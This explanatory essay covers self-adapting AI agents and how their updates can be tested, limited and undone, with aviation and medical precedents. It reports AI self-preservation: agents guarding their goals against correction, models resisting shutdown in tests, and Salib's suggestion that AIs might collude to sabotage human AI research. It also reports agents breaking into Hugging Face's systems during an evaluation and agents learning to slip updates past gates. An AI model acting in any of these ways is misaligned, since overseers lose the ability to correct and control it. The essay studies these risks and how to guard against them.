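An agent that can rewrite itself could also change its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an AI system that earns a reward for winning at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum reward whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

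Suppose a win counts as 1, the system now wins 60% of its games, and it would win only 10% if it stopped caring about chess. These numbers are invented, but the three types of agent come from the paper.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Keeping the goal | Replacing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, overlooking that it would play differently | 0.6 | 0.6 |
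| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how it would play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that it would otherwise lose at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that initially chooses the best actions will modify itself only in ways that leave it acting equally well by its original goal.

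This protection against drift is reassuring if the original goal was right, but it makes the agent hard to correct if the goal was wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist if its designers try to change the goal. It will also have a reason to turn off its own learning if learning would alter the goal.

A current model that loses its refusals while practising coding is not successfully guarding its earlier behaviour, which is some evidence that it is not a realistic agent in this sense. An operator can probably retrain it as easily as it drifted. The evidence is weak, because a system might guard one aim while its other habits change, or it might lack only the knowledge it needs to protect itself. A realistic agent has to predict what a modification will do to it, and an agent whose notes record that its ratings fell after the last two updates has begun to collect that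 knowledge.

The theorem mostly does not cover gradual learning. Everitt and colleagues do not count Sarsa or Q-learning as self-modification, because the learner follows one fixed rule for choosing actions based on its whole history, even though its actions change as that history grows. The shop's agent is similar as long as only its memory changes. Its rule is always to read the relevant notes and then reply. It never faces a choice between remaining careful and becoming generous with refunds, so even a realistic agent would have no opportunity to refuse the change.

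### Whether an AI would fear its successors

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems might hold back from improving themselves. The usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI are that it is hard to give such a system the right goals and that a system with the wrong ones may harm its makers. Salib thinks an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable version of itself. Words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, since the AI only has to act as if it had such an attitude.

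Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a better version of itself with the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is wasting metal, and it is powerful enough to get its way.

Copying the reward doesn't prevent this, because a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though it needed only half. He applies the argument to retraining as well as to building a separate successor, so an AI that can't be sure of keeping its goals through retraining should decline to retrain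 itself.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and giving an improved version the right goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks this one is by far the most likely, because recognizing the danger is easiest and controlling a successor's goals is hardest. An AI would then recognize the danger before it could improve itself, and would choose not to. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems had any say.

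However, an AI can understand this argument without acting on it. Salib himself reports that GPT-4 could explain it, and knowing that successors could be dangerous has not kept AI systems from helping to build them. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's work on new models. It may have no settled goals of its own to protect, or it may simply do the work that people give it.

Nor would the argument do much to restrain gradual adaptation. Salib limits it to deliberate improvement and sets aside improvement by fluke or through outside selection. The shop's agent picked up its refund habit without ever choosing to change. Even an agent that did examine each update might see little to object to. Suppose that every weekly update changes a random 1% of its decisions. Each version would agree with the previous one 99% of the time, but after a year the updates would have altered

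1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

of its decisions at least once.

An agent that did object to such changes would pose a different danger. Engineers correct a model by retraining it, so an AI that avoids retraining to protect its goals has the same reason to resist a safety update as a harmful one. Salib suggests that AI systems might work together to sabotage human research on more capable AI, which he presents as a way they could save people from superintelligence. But systems that did this would be overriding a decision that belongs to people, which would already be a loss of control.

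### What would settle the question

In controlled tests, some leading models have resisted shutdown, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, according to an investigation published that August by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Lasting learning played no evident part in either case. The shutdown tests did not measure whether models changed through use, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Both cases are reasons to take resistance and unauthorized action seriously in AI systems generally, but they don't show whether learning from use makes either more likely.

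Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list self-preserving behaviour and gradual drift among seven warning signs of loss of control, and report evidence of both. The crucial question is whether drift leads to self-preserving behaviour in the same system. Researchers could detect this by tracking an agent's acceptance of correction over a thousand tasks, but they would need further comparisons to find the cause.

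To test whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions, researchers could offer it two kinds of job that earn equally good ratings when finished, and have a supervisor interrupt half the jobs of one kind. For a second copy of the agent, power cuts would end the same number of jobs. If both copies merely came to prefer the uninterrupted work, they would be behaving like the robot that stays indoors. It would be more worrying if the first copy tried to stop the supervisor from intervening. Researchers could repeat the test with the interruptions left out of the agent's notes, to see whether its memory was responsible.

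Researchers could also test the effect of confidence by giving the agent a run of misleadingly good ratings and seeing whether it asks for permission less often. They could then show it that its supervisor has an excellent record. If the agent went back to asking more often, its operator could restore its deference by giving it better information. If it didn't, its deference would have declined for some other reason, and the operator could not rely on better information to restore it.

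To test whether the agent protects its goal, researchers could tell it that an update will change that goal, then see whether it lets the update go ahead. They would compare its response with that of a copy that has not learned from any tasks. Asking the agent to explain its objections would not be enough, since an agent can object to an update and still accept it.

Thorstad objects that the leading study of shutdown used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, that the most persistent resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, and that clearer requests might have removed the problem. Results would be more convincing if researchers used several models and tasks, stated plainly what the agent must do and why, and included simulated cases in which continuing would cause serious damage.

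They would also have to repeat the work as models improve. The most serious arguments concern systems that plan well enough to foresee a correction and prepare for it, so good behaviour from a poor planner is weak evidence about a better one. If successive models continued to accept clear requests to stop, even after long experience of how interruptions set back their tasks, there would be much less reason to expect learning to cause a catastrophic loss of control. If experience made them less likely to comply, and the effect was stronger in better planners, developers would have good reason to restrict what such systems can learn before making them more capable.

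## Whether changes can be tested, limited and undone

A developer who decides to restrict what a system can learn needs a way to enforce the restriction. Most proposals treat a lesson the way software companies treat a change to their code. The lesson takes effect only after passing a check, and the old version of the system stays available. This is fairly easy for notes and tools but harder for weights, because nobody can read a change to the weights and see what it will do.

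### One update through the pipeline

Suppose the online shop's agent finishes a day of chats and proposes a new note: "Customers with late parcels respond well to an immediate refund." Many agents would simply add it to their memory. *SKILL.nb* (2026) warns that without a check at this point, a single wrong update can silently corrupt later behaviour. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the basic rule for adding one:

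zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, uₜ) if Gate(uₜ) = 1, and zₜ otherwise

Here zₜ is the current agent and uₜ is the proposed update. The gate can be an automatic test, a person's approval, a company policy or a mix of these.

The software first records the note, the chats behind it, their ratings and the version of the agent that wrote it. The agent shouldn't be able to put the note into effect itself. In *EvoAgent* (2026), agents can propose changes to their written skills but never make them directly, and the system refuses a proposal if the skill has changed in the meantime. In *Argus* (2026), one role writes a new memory or skill and another, the Reviewer, approves it.

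Next, the shop makes two copies of the agent, adds the note to one, and gives both the same requests. *ETA* (2026) runs this kind of test on robots, and gives both copies the same random seed and computing budget so that neither benefits from luck or extra computing. It doesn't let its agents propose changes to their tools or safety rules. The shop's test should include requests from customers who only want to know where their parcel is. It should also count the cost of refunds, because the note will easily pass a test that compares only ratings.

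Some systems have a language model review changes before accepting them. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), the model gives a revised skill two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether it keeps the useful old rules and one for whether the new rule is general rather than a patch for one case. Both scores must exceed a threshold. The refund note could pass this check too, since it deletes nothing and applies to many customers. The model would need the shop's refund policy to detect the problem.

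Gates can also reject good updates. In one round reported in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the gate rejected two of three memory updates because they seemed to lower the score by 10.4 and 6.2 points. On a separate set of tasks, all three updated versions beat the original memory by at least 14.5 points, so the apparent losses were noise. Such false alarms waste useful lessons and tempt operators to loosen the gate. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* sensibly recommends setting the gate's strictness by how much damage a bad update could do.

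If the note passes, the shop uses it in a small share of chats and logs which version handled each one. Without that log, the shop can't tell whether a rise in refunds came from the note. To roll back, the shop deletes the note and restores the earlier version of anything the software built from it, such as a search index. It also needs to keep enough old versions. *EvoAgent* keeps only one, so rolling back would not remove a habit that becomes visible ten updates after it began.

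The same steps require more work for tools and weights.

| Step | New tool | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the code, its source and the packages it uses | Save the training examples, the settings and the old weights |
| Test on a copy | Run it on an isolated computer with fake customer records | Retest everything the agent does, since side effects can appear anywhere |
| Gate | A programmer reads the code and the permissions it needs | Someone judges the test results |
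| Release to a few users | Limit the accounts and data it can reach | Send a small share of chats to the new version |
| Watch | Log everything the tool reads and sends | Repeat the safety tests and compare with the version first approved |
| Roll back | Remove it and any later tools that depend on it | Restore the old weights and lose the useful lessons learned since |

Some products already do part of this. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memories only after someone approves them, while Claude Code writes its own notes but lets the user read and edit them. GitHub Copilot checks a remembered fact before using it. Practice is less reassuring in robotics. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), which proposes such a pipeline for robots, lists several recent self-improving systems with no reported check on updates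 before they take effect and no reported way to undo them.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Deleting the refund note changes what the agent does in future, but it doesn't recover refunds the shop has already paid. If the agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, restoring an earlier version of the agent won't retrieve it. Rolling back the agent also won't fix other systems that may have learned from its mistake, such as another shop's agent that copied the note or a new model that an engineer trained on the chats.

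Releasing an update to a few users first limits this kind of damage, but mainly when the fault is common. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 chats a day and tries the note in 1% of them. If it finds the refund habit in its accounts after a week, the habit has affected at most 700 chats instead of 70,000. But a fault that leaks an address in one chat in 10,000 would appear in the trial only once every 100 days on average. The shop would probably end the trial long before that and use the faulty note in every chat.

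For rare and serious faults, making the agent's actions reversible is safer than relying on reversing its updates. The shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, and require a person to approve any message that contains an address. A hospital could let its agent prepare drug orders but have a pharmacist send them. These measures slow the work, but they also protect against faults that nobody thought to test for.

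### How many tests are enough

Suppose an updated agent fails at some task with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than p. Solving for p gives approximately

p < 3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough for clumsy replies but not for leaked addresses, since at 10,000 chats a day, a rate just under 1% could mean almost a hundred leaks daily. The shop would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

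These figures assume that the tests resemble real chats and that someone notices every failure. A person reading one answer a minute would need 500 hours to read 30,000, so the shop would use an automated judge. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, 300 clean tests put the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, even a million tests won't detect it.

A self-adapting agent also keeps coming back with new updates. Suppose a gate passes a harmful update only 1% of the time. If the agent proposes 100 harmful updates and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

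1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real mistakes are probably not independent. If an agent writes a hundred similar bad refund notes, a gate may catch them all or pass them all. An agent that learns which proposals succeed could also gradually make more of the mistakes that the gate misses, without intending to deceive anyone.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, have a remedy for the accumulation of errors. The operator chooses a total error budget, such as 5%, and each update may use only part of it. A simple schedule gives the kth update a share of

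5% / (k × (k + 1))

The first update gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These shares never total more than 5%, however many updates there are, so the chance of ever accepting a bad update is also at most 5%.

This requires less testing than it might seem. If a bad update is one that fails at least 1% of the time, and an update must pass every test to be accepted, the first update needs 368 tests and the hundredth needs 1,216. The number grows slowly because each additional test cuts a bad update's chance of passing by the same proportion. An operator can therefore stay strict for a long time.

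However, Wu and colleagues' method limits only the chance of accepting an update that fails to improve a chosen measure. If the shop chose ratings, the refund note would count as an improvement and the guarantee would hold, even though the shop lost money. The method has also been tried only in a short demonstration, which does not show that the error rate stays within the set limit over a long run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses a further problem, that an update changes the conditions in which people judge it. Once word gets around that the shop gives easy refunds, it will attract customers who want them, and the earlier tests will no longer represent its chats. The paper's method corrects for such shifts and rejects an update when the evidence is inconclusive, but the paper does not prove that all the method's parts are safe in combination.

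### Limiting what training can change

Engineers can also restrict the training itself, so that fewer bad updates reach the gate. Warnings in an agent's instructions do not restrict training, and they restored only some of the refusals that Shao and colleagues saw disappear.

One method penalises the model for moving away from the version that passed its safety tests:

total loss = task loss + γ × D

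D = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Training adjusts the new model to make the total loss as small as possible. For each possible answer y, the safe model assigns probability p and the new model assigns probability q. D, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and γ sets how heavily differences count. Suppose the safe model refuses a request for a neighbour's address 99% of the time. D is about 0.02 if the new model refuses 95% of the time, and about 0.46 if it refuses only 60% of the time, so the penalty grows quickly as refusals become less frequent.

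*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares this penalty with Bach, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which leaves out the training examples most likely to do harm. They trained three models on four harmless sets of examples in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading. After each set, they gave the models 520 harmful requests, and an automated judge counted the unsafe answers. The table gives the average share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

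| Training method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| With a penalty for leaving the safe model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| On a random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| On examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The penalty hardly helped. It used no safety examples, so it may have kept the models' ordinary answers similar while doing little to protect their refusals.

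The successful method selects examples by the length of their gradients. An example's gradient is the list of changes it would make to the model's weights, and a longer gradient means larger changes overall. From each batch, Bach and colleagues discarded the examples with unusually high or low error, then kept the fifth of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median length. The examples with the longest gradients were mostly ordinary questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, whereas the model had learned to reply at length. The researchers think that training it to answer briefly pulls it back towards its behaviour before safety training. Simply capping the size of the changes helped little (31.2% on Qwen2.5), so the choice of examples matters.

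This result is useful because the method doesn't require a collection of dangerous requests. But it increases computing time by 51% and does not fully preserve safety. In a related experiment, before this training, Qwen2.5 answered 2.1% of the harmful requests unsafely and LLaMA-3.1 answered 3.2% unsafely. Results also varied widely between stages, especially for LLaMA-3.1.

Another approach lets the model learn from every example but removes the part of each change that would affect safety. For example, the shop's two-weight model started with w₁ at 0.6 and w₂ at 0.4, and refused any request scoring above 0.5. A customer's request for her own address scored w₁, and a request for a neighbour's address scored w₁ + w₂. To keep the agent refusing requests for neighbours' addresses, a change must leave that sum unchanged, which means it must have no component in the direction v = (1, 1)/√2.

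If g is the change that training asks for, the engineer applies this one instead:

g′ = g − v × (v · g)

To let customers see their own addresses, ordinary training would change the weights by (−0.6, 0). The component of this change along v is (−0.3, −0.3), and subtracting it leaves (−0.3, +0.3). The weights become 0.3 and 0.7. A customer's request for her own address now scores 0.3, so the agent answers it. A request for a neighbour's address still scores 1, whereas it scored only 0.4 after ordinary training.

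A large model has many such directions, and they move as it learns. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates them from 500 examples of safe answers, including refusals. About eight directions in each layer examined accounted for 90% of the effect. The method removes most of each change along these directions and adds a penalty like the one above, measured on the safety examples. After each new subject, it estimates the directions again and tests the model on 200 other harmful requests. If the safety score has fallen by more than 5%, the method gives the model a short round of extra safety training.

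Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on one subject after another, with 5,000 examples of each. The model's safety score is the average of its scores for refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| After training on | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
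| Programming | 43.6 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

After the first three subjects, the protected model scored 61.4 on them and the unprotected one scored 62.7, so the protection reduced ability only slightly. On Mistral, another model with 7 billion weights, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 without it. Most of the benefit came from the projection. The penalty and the extra safety training added 1.3 and 1.5 points.

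The protected model still lost about two points per subject, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued for twenty subjects, it would lose about forty points, nearly as much as the unprotected model lost in three. Small losses may be adding up because the penalty compares each version with the one before it. The scores also need independent confirmation. An average of 91.4 is possible only if the original model scored at least 74% for truthfulness. The newer models that Bach and colleagues trained scored around 40% on a test of the same name, though the two teams may have marked it differently.

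Projection isn't guaranteed to preserve safety exactly. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. They explain that it is a "first-order" approximation, which cancels the effect of a very small change, but real changes are larger and the leftover effects build up over many steps. They still got a better balance of safety and ability than with ordinary training, so projection may also help repair a model that has become less safe, with less loss of ability.

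These methods protect only behaviour that engineers thought to include in their examples or tests. They would not stop the agent from learning to give away refunds unless the shop supplied examples of refunds the agent should refuse. The experiments measured refusals, truthfulness and bias, but not whether a model still lets people correct it. Engineers could try to protect that behaviour in the same way, but they would first need good examples of it.

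### Learning inside an unchanged file

Restoring old weights normally means replacing the whole model. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to put new knowledge into a model's weights without changing the file that the developer released.

Their method uses the rounding in compressed models. To save space, a developer may store each weight as one of 16 codes, with one scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose the available values include 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 then rounds to 0.3, and this range is the "cell" of the code for 0.3. A weight can move from 0.30 to 0.34 while the model is running and still round to the same stored value.

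The weight that the model uses is

w = ŵ + M × tanh(u)

Here ŵ is the stored value, 0.3 in this example. M is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell minus a small safety margin, which gives 0.049. Training changes only u. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so w stays between 0.251 and 0.349 whatever the model learns. The update goes into a separate file, and deleting that file restores the original model exactly.

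Liu and colleagues prove that weights inside their cells always round back to the released codes, as long as the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. They also tested this on up to 24 billion of the weights in a 27-billion-weight model. In two long series of updates, a single weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell, so an operator should run the check as well as rely on the proof.

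How much a model learns can be measured. Across several published models, the method stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts. In a longer experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of facts one after another while rehearsing the earlier ones. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it became worse at learning. It recalled 76% of the first set just after learning it, but only 38% of the last set in one of the two runs. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning also fell from 67.7 to 54.0.

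The space inside the cells also runs out, so the released file stays the same for only a limited number of updates. Each update to the 8-billion-weight model used up roughly a third of the remaining space. To make more, the operator has to round the weights again and issue a new file. Each new rounding changed about a third of the codes.

Liu and colleagues don't know whether this cycle can go on indefinitely. They have shown that the method stores facts, but not that it can teach skills, and most of their experiments are single runs. They also list eight claims they dropped after checking their data, including one that issuing a new file causes no measurable loss. Five such events lowered scores on ability tests by an average of 0.8 points. This openness makes the remaining results more credible, though other teams still need to repeat them.

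A model's behaviour can change even when its stored file does not. The fall in common-sense reasoning happened while the stored codes matched the release, and an update full of false facts would pass the same check. Liu and colleagues say that "bit-identity does not transfer a certification of behaviour", and that an auditor should repeat the behavioural tests on the model people actually use. The same is true of agents with memories. One model that Shao and colleagues tested lost nearly half its refusals without any change to its weights.

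An earlier safety certificate therefore still covers the original model, which the operator can return to at any time, but not the updated one. In-cell learning makes a change to the weights almost as easy to remove as a note, but no easier to read. Removing the change also can't undo anything the agent did in the meantime.

### Who can afford the checks

People who think these systems are controllable can point out that most failures to catch problems so far happened because people didn't use checks that were already available. OpenAI could have held back the flattering version of GPT-4o if it had acted on its expert testers' doubts, and the shop could have stopped the refund habit by testing what refunds cost.

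Those who worry about constant updating can reply that each new version needs its own tests. A shop with 1,000 chats a day that updates its agent every night would need 30,000 tests a night to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or thirty tests for every real chat. If the agent updated itself after each chat, the shop would need 30 million tests a day. Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition. If one note in two hundred is bad, a manager who reviews twenty a day will see a bad one about every ten days and may well stop reading carefully.

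Testing updates costs a large operator little if it runs a single shared system. Cursor Tab releases a new version roughly every two hours, so running 30,000 tests on each would mean 360,000 tests a day, less than 0.1% of its 400 million daily requests. The shop can also save money by combining a month's lessons into one update, though it would learn from those chats later. Testing becomes unaffordable when thousands of small businesses each have a private copy that learns continuously. The operator then has to choose between slower learning and updates that nobody has properly tested.

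## How aviation, medicine, the law and AI companies have handled systems that change

Aircraft engineers had to choose between slower learning and untested changes long before software companies did. In the 1950s they began building flight controllers that adjusted themselves in the air, because no single setting works across all the conditions a very fast aircraft flies in. Engineers flew these controllers before anyone had a good theory of when the controllers were stable, and most of that theory was developed after a fatal crash.

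### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air, and came back down at several times the speed of sound. A small movement of a control surface turns the plane sharply in thick air but does very little in thin air.

Engineers call the strength of a controller's response its gain. Suppose the plane's nose is pointing slightly the wrong way, and the controller makes one correction at a time. If k is the gain and b is how well the control surface grips the air, then

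new error = (1 − b × k) × old error

When b × k is 0.5, each correction halves the error. When it is 1.9, the plane swings almost as far off course the other way, then back again. Above 2, every swing is larger than the last. In thin air b is small, so k can be high, but as the plane descends, b rises and k has to fall.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* how a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, dealt with this. It monitored its commands to the control surfaces for oscillation at about half a cycle per second, where trouble usually started. If the oscillation exceeded a set threshold, the controller lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised the gain. In terms of the update rule from Shao and colleagues, the gain was θ, the part that changed, while the procedure f, which people had written, stayed the same.

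The MH-96 adaptive flight controller kept its gain as high as possible, and therefore always close to instability. Only one of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, and pilots generally rated that aircraft at least as highly as the other two. The controller was also very reliable over 65 flights, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). But pilots usually didn't notice when a component failed, partly because the controller compensated for it. An operator may welcome that compensation, but it also deprives people of a warning that something has failed.

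On 15 November 1967, a minute after Major Michael Adams launched from a B-52 bomber, an electric motor in an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and NASA (2015) says engineers had assumed it would be safe at any height. Adams reported warning lights. The plane was slowly turning sideways, but ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The plane came out of it after three turns, upside down and diving, and at 10:34:37 the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

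The MH-96 controller helped make the accident fatal, though it did not start it. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr attribute the break-up to forces from oscillations that the MH-96 was known to produce near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and they think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. They also think he could very likely have recovered if ground controllers had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

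The off switch would probably have worked, but the rest of the loop that Chin and colleagues say control requires failed. Adams had unreliable instruments and an extremely high workload, and the people on the ground who could see that something was wrong didn't tell him. Wiener had made the same point about off switches seven years earlier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this accident as the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. That is a good record, although few crewed vehicles have had such a controller.

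Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, modelling the electrical fault as one control surface losing 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated plane drifted sideways, spun and developed oscillations much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the plane completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. They concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

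That claim is too strong for a simulation of one fault chosen after the crash. They had no recorded data from the flight, and their model never recovered from the spin, although the real plane did. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious, and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to the instability". Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and put more weight on how the electrical, control and instrument failures combined. A better controller might have saved Adams, but his instruments would still have been unreliable.

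### Controllers that were stable on paper

Engineers next tried to prove that adaptive controllers were stable. They had learned that the MIT rule, a popular adjustment rule from 1958, could make a system unstable. By the end of the 1970s they had proofs for several new families of controller.

These proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the machine, including a limit on how complicated its behaviour could be. But every machine has fast vibrations that its designer leaves out of the mathematics. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that such omissions could be disastrous when combined with even a small persistent disturbance.

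A simplified version of their argument needs only one adjustable setting, k, which changes at the rate

rate of change of k = w × e

Here e is the difference between what the machine does and what it should do, and w is another signal taken from the machine. If e goes to zero, k stops changing. But suppose an outside hum adds a ripple of size a to e and a ripple of size c to w, and that the two rise and fall together. When both are positive their product is positive, and when both are negative it is positive again. On average the product is ½ × a × c, so after a time t

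k ≈ starting value + ½ × a × c × t

If a and c are both 0.1, k rises by 0.005 a second, or 18 an hour, for as long as the hum lasts. If the hum is half as strong, both ripples are half the size and k rises a quarter as fast, but it keeps rising. Eventually k becomes so large that the vibrations the designer left out make the system unstable.

In one of their simulations, the machine's output appeared to settle into a small, steady ripple while k kept drifting, and then the system went unstable. Anyone watching only the output would have thought the system was working. The refund agent that passed five rounds of tests before it failed had a different fault, but its good behaviour also gave no warning.

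Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive controllers "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They relied on mathematics and simulation, not flight tests, and not every input they tried caused instability. But they had found a real gap between the proofs and how actual machines behave. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the remedies researchers developed during the 1980s. Some relied on commands varied enough for the controller to learn the right settings, and others changed the rule for adjusting those settings.

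One well-known change adds a leak:

rate of change of k = w × e − σ × k

With σ at 0.01 and the same hum as before, k stops rising, on average, at 0.5, where 0.01 × k equals 0.005. The leak limits the drift, but it also always pulls k towards zero, even when a different value would work better. Designers therefore usually make it pull towards a value they already trust.

Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which includes the penalty for moving away from a safe model. That penalty hardly helped the language models that Bach and colleagues trained. Limiting a flight controller's settings limits its behaviour because it has only a few settings and engineers can calculate their effects. A language model has billions of weights, and even a small change in them can make it answer a request it used to refuse.

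NASA later used a cautious form of adaptation in its Space Launch System, a large rocket for carrying astronauts beyond Earth orbit. A conventional controller with fixed gains does most of the steering. An added component strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA kept this component simple enough to analyse with traditional measures of stability, and in 2013 it tested the software on a fighter jet that flew more than 100 trajectories resembling the rocket's. Adaptation was worth having because NASA's review of launch failures between 1990 and 2002 suggested that better guidance and control might have reduced the harm in over 40% of those that began with some other malfunction.

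Aviation therefore developed the capability before it established control the first time. Pilots flew with the MH-96 for years before the proofs of the 1970s, and those proofs needed repair in the 1980s. Engineers followed a better order with the rocket because they could draw on all of this, including the crash.

European regulators have been more cautious with machine learning. The first guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in December 2021, covered models frozen at approval and excluded those that keep learning in operation. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work with them as a team, and left more advanced automation for later. Developers have to consider whether their training data are correct and complete and whether the model might behave in unintended ways, but this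 kind of evidence describes the model as it was when engineers tested it.

In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels, and that EASA plans a second one in 2026 to apply the rules to the different parts of aviation. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. This approach gives the maker of a frozen model a fairly clear route to approval but offers much less to someone who wants a neural network to retrain itself in flight.

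### Medical devices with a plan for change

Medical device makers have the opposite complaint, that strict rules can prevent improvements. If every change to a diagnostic program required a new application to the regulator, the maker might leave a known weakness unfixed for years. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain future changes along with the device. The maker describes these changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and doesn't need to submit a new application for changes that stay within it.

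In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks device makers for a plan in three parts. The maker first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering what data it will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release it. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The device's intended use must stay the same.

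An early example was Caption Guidance, a program that helps a person position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its maker had included a plan for later modifications.

Suppose a program looks at brain scans and alerts a doctor when it finds signs of bleeding. Under its update plan, the maker can retrain the program on scans from new hospitals. Each new version must detect bleeding in at least 94% of a reserved set of 1,000 scans that show it, and in at least 90% of those from each make of scanner. It must also raise no more false alarms than the old version.

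1. The maker collects new scans, has specialists label them, and checks that none comes from a patient in the reserved set.
2. It retrains a copy of the program. Hospitals go on using the old version.
3. The new version finds 960 of the 1,000 bleeds, compared with 940 before. But on one make of scanner it finds only 170 of 200, or 85%, so it fails.
4. The maker adds more scans from that scanner and retrains. The next version finds 184 of the 200 and passes the other tests too.
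5. The maker releases it, tells hospitals what has changed, and watches its performance. If the program starts missing bleeds, the maker restores the old version.

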